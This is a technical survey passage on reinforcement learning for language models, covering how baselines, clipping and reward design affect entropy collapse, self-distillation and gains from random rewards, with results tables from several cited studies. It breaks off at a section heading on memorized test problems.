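Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the expected update unchanged, but it can determine whether a run settles on a response sampled early. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Beyond variance reduction*, mainly for the natural policy gradient. In one test, the better of two responses earned 1 and the other earned 0. With a baseline of −1, the advantages were 2 and 1, so whichever response the algorithm sampled became more probable. In 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 percent settled on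 the response that earned nothing.

A baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem in this example. The better response then has a positive advantage and the worse one has a negative advantage, so sampling either one moves the policy toward the better response.

Researchers usually use a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates, meaning how much they scatter around their average. Chung and colleagues showed that variance can't fully explain a baseline's effect. They gave three responses rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and starting probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 percent. With the baseline that minimizes the variance, some of 15 runs settled on the response worth 0.7. When they raised that baseline by 0.5, all 15 runs reached the best response, and when they lowered it by 0.5, some runs again failed to reach it. Both changes add exactly the same variance, but they differ in how often a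 sampled response becomes more probable merely because the algorithm sampled it.

Every run also reached the best response when the baseline was the current policy's average reward, which GRPO estimates from its group of samples. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline, the natural policy gradient reaches the best response with probability 1, even when the rewards are noisy, if the step size adjusts suitably. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, so no response becomes rare too quickly for the algorithm to sample it again.

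Chung and colleagues also found that a low baseline encourages commitment and a high one discourages it under the ordinary policy gradient. But a run using this method can recover, and they prove that the method converges in the two-response problem.

Fine-tuning on unselected samples corresponds to the ordinary method with no baseline. In the two-response policy, the probabilities drift but never settle permanently on one response. In practice, though, a response can become so rare that it is unlikely to be sampled again for a long time. If its probability has fallen to one in a million, it has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing among the next 10,000 samples. A baseline of 1 would stop the drift because every advantage would be zero.

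### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Chance does more damage when each new model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose each round draws a fixed number of responses and the next model reproduces their proportions exactly. The expected share of every response stays the same from round to round, but a response missing from one batch has a probability of zero from then on, so eventually only one response is left. If A started at 0.9, it is the one left in 90 percent of runs, and B is in the rest. With 100 samples per round, the expected value of p(1 − p), a measure of the remaining variety, halves about every 69 rounds.

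Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and found that quality declined over the generations and that rare content disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, finding that the decline depended on discarding the earlier data. When they kept the original human-written text and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse.

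That answer applies to long chains of models, and we can infer little from it about a single round of fine-tuning. More recent experiments use few rounds and often filter the samples, which adds outside information each round. Chaudhry's three filtered rounds, for instance, ended at 70.1 percent greedy accuracy, compared with 66.9 percent for a single round on the same prompts.

### Self-distillation on code

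Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested whether one round of training on a model's own samples can help without any check on correctness. In their method, *simple self-distillation*, they sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty responses and single-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They then tested six models on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems.

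| Model | Temperature, top-k and top-p for the training samples | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8, 20, 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6, 20, 0.8 | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1, 20, 0.95 | 54.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6, 20, 0.8 | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2, 20, 0.95 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2, none, 1.0 | 69.1% | 74.4% |

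The expected update is zero at a temperature of 1 without truncation, but none of the six used that setting, so the gains are consistent with the identity. They show that changing q through the sampler can improve a model even when nobody checks the answers.

Training on unselected samples does not necessarily make a model's frequent outputs more frequent. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the next symbol in a half-written expression, one token is right and many unlikely ones are wrong. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens could each begin a good solution. Truncation during sampling removes the unlikely tokens in both places. A temperature above 1 then evens out the probabilities of the remaining tokens. This changes little at a lock, where only one or two tokens remain, but it keeps several tokens likely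 at a fork. Rare tokens therefore lose probability, and the most frequent token at a fork may lose some too.

The results fit this account. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@5 rose from 53.5 to 71.6 percent, a larger gain than in pass@1, so the model had not simply narrowed to one solution per problem.

The sampler is responsible for the gain, but changing the sampling settings of the original model did not match it in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They tried a range of temperatures on the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and its pass@1 stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 percent. The trained model beat the best of these settings by 11.8 points. The margins were 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They argue that training does better because it can change each position separately, while one global setting has to treat locks and forks alike.

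Some of the 5.3-point difference for GPT-OSS-20B may come from the test settings, because the original model was tested without truncation and the trained model was tested with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95.

Small margins also need a control for measurement noise. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems with greedy decoding. It appeared to learn six problems and forget nine, mostly because the server grouped the requests differently. When they estimated each problem's success rate from 128 samples, only one problem changed status. Zhang and colleagues used ten samples per problem, which is better than a single greedy answer, but a margin of one or two points on 131 problems is still weak evidence. The gains for the two Qwen instruct models are much too large to be noise. They also appear on an older set of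 374 problems, where Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved by 8.5 points.

To test whether the model was learning from the good programs among its samples, Zhang and colleagues raised the training temperature to 2.0 and turned off truncation. About 62 percent of the outputs then contained no extractable code, and many became gibberish in several languages. Fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-Instruct on all of them still raised its best pass@1 to 48.1 percent and its pass@5 to 64.0 percent. This is strong evidence that a model can improve without correct solutions in its training data.

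The mechanism in that test is less certain. According to the paper's theory, a model that perfectly fits untruncated samples behaves like the original model sampled at the training temperature multiplied by the test temperature. Sampling the original at that temperature should then work equally well, but no setting in the sweep came near 48.1 percent. Presumably, either the fit was imperfect in a way that helped, or the sweep missed the right setting.

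Training on programming problems also changed behaviour on other tasks. The two 30B models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on most other tests, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5 to 31.7 percent on writing shell commands. On a 2024 mathematics competition, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7 to 0.3 percent, often because it answered with a block of code, a format common in the training samples, when the question required a number.

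*UniSD* (2026) reports less favourable results. A self-distillation baseline labelled SSD scored at or slightly below the untrained model on both training and test questions. The comparison covered only datasets on which the baselines had already done worse than the untrained model, so it is weak evidence of how often the method fails.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a far larger loss. The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.6, a language model, on records of agents carrying out long tasks. Its average score was 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on 1,181 unfiltered records, and 0.421 after training on the same number of filtered records. The paper attributes the drop to the low quality of the unfiltered data. But poor quality alone can't be enough to cause a loss, because Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved after training on text that was mostly unusable as code.

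By the q − p identity, the expected first update would have been zero if the unfiltered records had matched what GLM-4.6 produces for the same prompts, failures included. The loss of half the score therefore suggests a different cause, either a mismatch between the records and the model's own distribution or overfitting from repeated training on a small dataset. Sampling new records at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and using each one only once, would help to show whether the failures caused the loss.

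## Why rewarding successes narrows the range of outputs

The expected change to a model trained on its own unselected samples is zero, but it is usually nonzero when rewards differ between responses. In most published runs on mathematics and code, the policy's entropy falls quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families without a KL penalty. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning*, likewise conclude that many policy-gradient algorithms reduce entropy as a normal part of training.

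A reward that works exactly as intended can lower entropy, so the sharpening in these results does not by itself establish the frequency explanation, even though that explanation predicts it.

### When an update lowers entropy

The entropy of a policy is H = −Σ p(y) log p(y). It is zero if the policy always gives the same response. With two responses, the maximum is about 0.693, when each has a probability of one half.

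In the small policy with one logit per response, a slight increase in θ(y) changes H at the rate −p(y)(log p(y) + H). Since −H is the average of log p(y), raising the logit of a response with an above-average log-probability lowers the entropy, and raising the logit of a rarer one increases it. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives

change in H ≈ −Cov(log p(y), change in θ(y)).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from earlier work by Liu, and *CE-GPPO* (2025) contains a step-by-step derivation. Substituting the logit changes of the ordinary policy gradient gives

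change in H ≈ −step size × Cov(log p(y), p(y) × advantage).

For the natural policy gradient, the second quantity is the advantage alone. Under either method, entropy tends to fall when likely responses have high advantages and to rise when rare responses do.

Suppose a policy gives response A with probability 0.8 and response B with probability 0.2. One of them earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. One expected update with a step size of 1 has these effects:

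| | A earns the reward | B earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages of A and B | +0.2, −0.8 | −0.2, +0.8 |
| Logit changes of A and B | +0.16, −0.16 | −0.16, +0.16 |
| Probability of A (0.800 before) | 0.846 | 0.744 |
| Entropy (0.500 before) | 0.429 | 0.569 |
| Change in entropy from the formula | −0.071 | +0.071 |
| Actual change in entropy | −0.071 | +0.069 |

The increase in the last column is temporary. If B keeps earning the reward, it overtakes A on the fourth step, and every later step lowers the entropy. Both rewards therefore lead to a policy with almost no entropy, even though the second replaces the common response with the rare one.

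Falling entropy alone is not evidence that training ignored the reward. When a prompt has only one correct response, a policy that always gives it has zero entropy. To tell whether training reinforced the rewarded responses or the ones the model already produced often, a researcher also has to know which responses became more probable.

### Why entropy usually falls from the start

Under the formula, entropy could rise early in training, but Cui and colleagues found that it fell from the beginning. They attribute this to the models being well calibrated, meaning that responses to which a model assigns high probability are more often correct. Likely responses then tend to have high advantages, which makes the covariance positive. The reward and frequency explanations both predict a fall in this case, so observing it is little evidence for one over the other.

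They tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO without clipping. For each prompt, they calculated the covariance among the sampled responses, using the average log-probability per token so that response length would not dominate. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and was high when entropy was falling fastest. It was also higher on easier prompts, as expected if the model's most likely responses to those prompts are usually correct.

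The results section describes the two quantities' curves only as similar, although the abstract says that they "matched exactly". *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy from one step to the next. The paper suggests that the theory doesn't match practice because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses a different optimizer. The formula seems to explain the general direction of entropy over a run much better than its changes between steps.

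Cui and colleagues also fitted validation performance with the equation R = −a exp(H) + b, where H is entropy and a and b depend on the model and the training data. If entropy reaches zero, the equation gives a maximum performance of b − a. Using only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, they predicted final performance 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 percentage points on mathematics and 1.9 on code. These predictions are close, but they don't show that running out of entropy stops the improvement. Performance rises and entropy falls as a model learns, so the two would be related even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues also caution that studies with other models or with training data from other policies found different patterns.

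### Raising successes and lowering failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models with each half of the update separately to find out whether the narrowing comes from making correct responses more likely or wrong ones less likely. In positive-only training, correct responses received a reward of +1 and the model did not train on the others. In negative-only training, wrong responses received −1 and the model did not train on the correct ones.

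With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, positive-only training reduced entropy rapidly, while negative-only training kept it close to the starting model's level. GRPO and PPO, which train on both correct and incorrect responses, fell in between. Positive-only training quickly raised accuracy under greedy decoding but soon plateaued, and its advantage over the starting model disappeared when the model had more than eight attempts per problem. Negative-only training reached a similar single-attempt accuracy without training on any correct responses.

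The difference was larger for Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its usual long reasoning switched off. Negative-only training brought its accuracy on the MATH test set to 94.0 percent, compared with 93.9 percent for GRPO and 94.5 percent for the untrained model with reasoning switched on. Positive-only training did not improve the model.

Zhu and colleagues explain the narrowing at the level of individual tokens. Rewarding a sampled token lowers the logits of all the others, including those that could also begin a correct answer. Penalizing a sampled token raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. These effects differ for each sample, but on average, positive-only and negative-only training have the same gradient. The positive-only loss is minus the probability of a correct response, and the negative-only loss is the probability of a wrong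 one. These probabilities sum to one, so the losses differ only by a constant.

As an example, the table shows the logit changes for the earlier three-response policy, where A and B are correct and C is wrong, with a step size of 1.

| Training | Sampled response | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | A (30% of samples) | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Positive-only | B (10%) | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
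| Positive-only | Average over all samples | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| Negative-only | C (60%) | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Negative-only | Average over all samples | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |

If both methods have the same expected update, the large difference in entropy must come from something the expectation leaves out, plausibly chance. In positive-only training, each sampled success lowers the probability of the other, so their relative probabilities depend heavily on which one the model happens to sample. Once C has almost disappeared, positive-only training still updates on nearly every response. This amounts to fine-tuning on unselected samples, which gradually lose variety by chance, whereas negative-only training has almost nothing left to update on.

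This agrees with Chung and colleagues' finding that low baselines encourage commitment, since for rewards of 0 and 1, positive-only training amounts to using a baseline of 0 and negative-only training a baseline of 1. Zhu and colleagues also took several gradient steps on each batch, so the later steps used slightly outdated samples. Their experiment doesn't show how much the baseline and the outdated samples each contributed.

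### Changing the balance between the two halves

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, kept GRPO's advantage for successes and divided the advantage for failures by a number δ, so failures get more weight when δ is below 1 and less when it is above 1. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on programming problems, giving successes more weight made entropy collapse faster, and giving failures more weight slowed the collapse.

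Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. It adds a term to the covariance formula, equal to the entropy times the difference between the total weight on successes and the total weight on failures. As printed, this term raises entropy when successes have more weight, which contradicts the paper's text and experiments. For fresh samples the term should not be there, because adding a constant to every advantage leaves the expected update unchanged. If the model solves a prompt with probability s, δ scales the expected update for that prompt by 1 − s + s/δ without changing its direction. With s and δ both at 0.5, the update is 1.5 times as large, so by the covariance formula, entropy should change faster, not slower. The measured effect of δ therefore probably comes from sampling noise and other features of actual training, as in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues.

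Giving failures more weight also had a drawback. In the 7B model, it concentrated the changes to the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, in a single direction that mostly suppressed tokens not used in code. This direction accounted for 78 to 96 percent of the change (measured by squared size), compared with about 61 percent when successes and failures had equal weight. The effect was weaker in a 32B model.

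The extra entropy did not give the model a wider range of correct programs either. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, the run with δ = 0.5 solved 60.5 percent of problems within 100 attempts, while ordinary GRPO solved 62.5 percent. Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between entropy and this score across the methods they compared.

The proposed method, FADE, adjusts δ during training. It starts with equal weights and lowers δ, to a minimum of 0.3, when entropy falls below a target. A target of half the initial entropy worked best. FADE also gives harder problems more weight early in training. It solved 68.2 percent of the problems within 100 attempts. Entropy collapsed in a test that adjusted only the emphasis on hard problems, and the model lost diversity in one that adjusted only δ, so entropy control alone can't explain the gain.

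### The bias toward correct responses that were already likely

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) measured what happens to individual correct responses, which entropy does not show. They worked in formal theorem proving, where a program checks every step of a proof, so a wrong argument can't earn the reward by luck. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs of each.

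For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the sampled proofs by their probability under the starting model, then checked whether each correct proof was more probable after training. Training usually raised the probability of the highest-ranked correct proofs but almost never raised that of the lowest-ranked ones. They call this *rank bias*. It is among the most direct evidence of a frequency effect because all the correct proofs earned the same reward.

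More frequent sampling can't fully explain rank bias, because every proof in the comparison had appeared in the training samples. The GRPO objective doesn't favour likely responses either, as He and colleagues point out, and they suspect that the optimizer causes the bias. Common proofs may also share many steps, so that an update on one makes the others more likely. An unusual proof would gain little from those updates and lose probability as the others gained it.

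One attempt to correct the bias made the reward depend on each proof's probability rank within its group. A correct proof earned about 0.75 if it was the most probable in the group, rising to about 1 if it was the least probable. Wrong proofs still earned nothing. Another attempt took more gradient steps on each batch. The early steps push the likely proofs to the clipping limit, so the later steps act mainly on the rarer ones.

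| Training method | Theorems solved during training, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| No updates | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two gradient steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Rank-dependent reward | 8,023 |
| Both | 8,065 |

With both changes, training raised the probability of rare correct proofs more often than that of common ones. The last three runs also used a KL penalty five times as strong as ordinary GRPO's. He and colleagues state that the stronger penalty alone did not substantially improve results when the model had many attempts, but the table doesn't show its effect separately.

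### Remedies for entropy collapse

Clipping is a simple way to influence entropy. With the common upper limit of 1.2 times the old probability, updates on one batch can raise a token's probability from 80 to 96 percent, but a token at 1 percent can reach only about 1.2 percent, so the limit restrains rare tokens most. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that this upper limit lowers entropy, while the corresponding lower limit raises it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also considers clipping in connection with random rewards.

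Clip-higher, which loosens the upper clipping limit, preserves more of the updates that increase entropy, according to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). It has no effect if the algorithm takes only one gradient step per batch, because the algorithm calculates that step before the probabilities have changed.

Cui and colleagues instead restricted updates from the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov excludes a few randomly chosen tokens with positive covariance from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. The following averages over seven mathematics benchmarks come from *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open-source training library verl.

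| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. According to the page, scores improved on all benchmarks, but its own figures include exceptions. For example, Clip-Cov lowered the 32B model's score on the AMC competition from 69.7 to 67.2. Clip-higher raised the same model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 21.8 to 35.6 but lowered its MATH-500 score from 84.2 to 77.2.

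A more direct remedy is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards entropy itself. Cui and colleagues report that simple versions did not work. *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that such bonuses bias the update, and proposes controlling entropy by training on samples drawn at adjusted temperatures. A bonus also favours a wider spread of responses whether the additional ones are good or useless.

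Longer training doesn't help much on its own. In the runs by Cui and colleagues, the last 1,600 of 2,400 steps produced less than 7 percent of the performance gain. Decugis and colleagues periodically moved the network's last four layers back toward their weights from before reward training. These resets helped ordinary GRPO, but when failures had extra weight, they erased most of the gains because most of the learning was in those layers.

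More recent comparisons give further reason not to treat high entropy as a goal. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7B model still scored 71.0 percent on MATH500. Another method, Clip-Cov, had the best average at 3B, but at 7B its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8 percent to 0.2 percent within 400 steps as responses grew to the length limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes some low-entropy runs as productive sharpening and recommends interpreting entropy alongside validation results.

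### Agent training, where entropy can rise

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports a different pattern in models trained on multi-step activities, such as household tasks in a text-based simulation or shopping on a simulated website. Entropy fell, then rose sharply, and the cycle repeated.

The initial fall came from learning the required format. Early in training, the models produced many different malformed actions, which received no reward, and training quickly shifted probability to a smaller set of valid ones. Reward drove this narrowing, since the outputs that became less likely were ones the models had often produced.

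Li and colleagues attribute the later rise in entropy to successful and failed attempts having similar internal representations. Because of this similarity, weight changes that made a failed attempt less likely also made successful ones less likely. Valid attempts were by then among the model's most probable outputs, so when their probability fell, the covariance between log-probability and its change became negative and entropy rose. The covariance formula gives the right direction here only if it uses the actual changes in probability. The advantages alone would give the wrong direction because they do not include the effect of one response's update on another.

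The rise in entropy did not lead to useful exploration. The models repeated more sentences and more often selected product attributes that were not on the webpage. As their attempts became more varied, successes and failures became easier to tell apart, and training started to favour the successes again. Entropy then fell until the attempts were too similar again.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues added a loss term that pushes the representations of successful and failed attempts apart. The term stabilized training and raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B on the shopping task by 3.13 percentage points. It also raised the success rate to 79.69 percent for a Llama model whose rate had collapsed to zero under GRPO training.

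## What happens when rewards are random

When a coin toss decides every reward and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, the expected policy gradient is zero, so on average training should neither improve the model nor make it worse. In 2025, however, researchers found that random rewards could raise one model's mathematics score by more than 20 points.

### Large gains on Qwen2.5-Math

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with GRPO. They sampled 16 responses to each problem, took eight gradient steps on each batch and used no KL penalty. They changed only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. AIME is a harder school competition.

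| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| One particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities other than 0.5. At 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, each run eventually gained 15 to 20 points after drifting in no clear direction for a while. At 0.001, more than 98 percent of the groups of 16 responses contained no reward and so had no effect on the model. On average, about one of the 64 groups in each batch produced an update. The model did not change when the probability was zero.

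The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study. Rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, while rewards for correct answers kept a clear advantage.

The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved more slowly with random rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat with random, format and incorrect rewards, and Meta's Llama models improved little or got worse.

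### Code as a common and useful habit

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math did often before training but the other models did not. They found that it wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers and then guessed what the code would print, since it could not run it. After training on random rewards, it did this in as many as 95.6 percent of answers. The table gives each model's behaviour before training, and the last column gives the effect of forcing every answer to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python.

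| Model | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to use code (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

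(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, the paper gives 28.0 percent in one place and 35.0 in another. Only 28.0 is consistent with the model's overall accuracy.)

The Qwen2.5-Math models often used code, and it was useful to them. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT also used it often, but were less accurate when they did, and the Llama model did not use it. If training on random rewards amplifies whatever a model already does often, only the Qwen2.5-Math models should benefit, which is roughly what happened.

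But more frequent code can't explain the whole gain. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had moved to 95.6 percent code while its accuracy with and without code stayed the same, its score would have risen to about 59.5 percent. That is a gain of 10 points, less than half of the 21.4 points that Shao and colleagues measured. The estimate is rough because the model may have tended to use code on easier problems.

Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any response that contained Python. Training on the format reward then no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on the wrong-answer reward still produced the full gain on MATH-500, but smaller gains on harder tests than before. Shao and colleagues suggest that training can also bring out other helpful behaviors, such as less repetition.

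### How clipping could favour common outputs

A zero expected gradient can't explain why code use rose so consistently. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping caused the increase. Clipping could affect their runs because they took several gradient steps on each batch.

Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token from a response with a positive advantage stops contributing once ρ exceeds 1.2. A token from a response with a negative advantage stops contributing once ρ falls below 0.8. When the rewards are random, the average effect depends only on ρ:

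- If ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages both contribute, and they cancel.
- If ρ is above 1.2, only negative advantages contribute, so the average push is downward.
- If ρ is below 0.8, only positive advantages contribute, so the average push is upward.

Clipping thus tends to pull a token's probability back after chance has moved it too far in either direction. But common tokens, those that start with a probability above about 0.83, cannot reach the upper limit. For a token at 0.85, that limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, and no probability can exceed 1, so the downward push never applies. The upward push still applies if its probability falls below 0.68. A token at 0.02 has limits of 0.024 and 0.016 and can easily cross both.

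The upper limit also restricts rare tokens more than common ones when we measure the change in log-odds, which is closer to what an update adjusts. Going from 0.02 to 0.024 raises a token's log-odds by 0.19, compared with 0.41 for going from 0.50 to 0.60 and 1.79 for going from 0.80 to 0.96. A run of random rewards that happens to favor a common token can therefore raise its log-odds much more before clipping stops the increase.

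If training with random rewards reinforced the outputs a model already produces often, the effect would come from frequency alone, because random rewards contain no information about the response. Such training would improve accuracy only in models whose common habits happen to be good.

To test the idea, Shao and colleagues trained without clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the training code, or they cut training to one gradient step per batch by either enlarging the mini-batch or sampling fewer responses. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose, and the model used code in its responses more often. Without clipping, token probability stayed roughly constant, and random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

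The comparison is imperfect because both changes to the batch size also cut the number of gradient steps by a factor of eight, so those models may have had too little training to change much. Deleting the clipping avoids this problem. Results without clipping varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. A large gain in a single run therefore doesn't require clipping, although clipping may make such gains more consistent. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of their paper, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision they present clipping bias as the explanation for the gains.

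### Evidence for and against the clipping explanation

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with two algorithms that follow the true policy gradient or a close variant of it. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and REBEL fits the changes in log-probability to the differences in reward. With both algorithms, performance stayed flat under random rewards and rose only under correct ones.

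PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, changed the model's performance considerably. GRPO improved it with one random seed and reduced it with another. Oertell and colleagues conclude that shortcuts such as clipping make these algorithms depart from the true gradient, and that researchers should be careful about using them to draw conclusions about reasoning.

When rewards come from a fair coin, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't create a preference for common responses. Swapping all the ones and zeros gives an equally likely set of rewards, which has the same standard deviation but flips the sign of every advantage, so each response's expected advantage is zero. Clipping is therefore the likelier cause of any systematic drift.

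They found such a drift in a much simpler problem, a choice between two options with equal average rewards. REINFORCE did not drift toward either option, while GRPO drifted toward whichever one the starting policy chose more often. This is a direct demonstration of a frequency effect, without language, code or memorized answers. It doesn't show that the effect controls accuracy in a language model. If the effect did control accuracy, two runs from the same starting model should have moved in the same direction, but they moved in opposite directions.

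*Exploration vs Exploitation* gives more evidence against clipping as the cause of the gains. The researchers repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping, using the learning rate, group size and clipping limit from the original study. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with clipping declined. Clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of the tokens.

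Entropy consistently fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it. The first-order entropy formula predicts no change under random rewards, so both changes come from effects it leaves out. In the paper's derivation for two responses without clipping, random updates are as likely to raise the log-odds between the responses as to lower them. On average, these updates reduce entropy if the more common response has a probability below about 0.82 and increase it if the probability is higher.

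Under random rewards, a very common response can lose more probability from bad luck than it gains from good luck, because it has little room left to grow. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.90, and luck is equally likely to move its log-odds up or down by 1. Its probability becomes 0.96 or 0.77, which average about 0.86. In this simple setting, unclipped training on random rewards makes a dominant response slightly less common on average, the opposite of what the frequency explanation predicts. So whether random rewards sharpen a policy depends on the algorithm.

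The paper also includes a mathematical argument that clipping is too weak to matter. With typical settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that points in random directions and mostly cancels, while a bias points the same way every time. Summed over n independent samples, the noise grows roughly with the square root of n and the bias grows with n. A bias one seventeenth as large as the noise would match it after about 17², or roughly 300, samples, and a single batch contains more than that. The actual bias may be much smaller, since the bound gives only its maximum size. The unclipped runs that improved are therefore better evidence for the paper's claim than the inequality is.

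### Whether stronger models benefit more

The same researchers found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its larger R1 model, went from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped random-reward training. Its gradients exploded around step 150, and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

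When the training problems came from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the Qwen team, made steady early gains. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not match the 7B model's gains even on the easier problems. The researchers conclude that random rewards help models that already answer most of the training problems correctly.

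The paper's theory compares random rewards with correct ones. If c of the G responses in a group are correct, switching to random rewards reduces the total advantage of the correct responses by an average of c(G − c)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so stronger models lose less.

But the formula doesn't explain why a model would improve. It gives the same loss of 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 responses are correct, because correct rewards also give the correct responses little total advantage in that case. Under random rewards, the expected total advantage of the correct responses is zero for any c. The variance of that total, c(G − c)/(4G), is largest when half the responses are correct, which fits the researchers' observation that models starting near 50 percent accuracy fluctuated much more than those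 near 70 percent.

The experiments are more persuasive than this theory, and they contradict the view that only Qwen-Math models can benefit from random rewards. They are less useful for deciding whether the models had already seen the test problems. According to the paper, both the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B show signs of contamination on MATH-500. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is stronger than the Llama models that Shao and colleagues tested, but it also had more opportunity to memorize answers.

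### Memorized test problems

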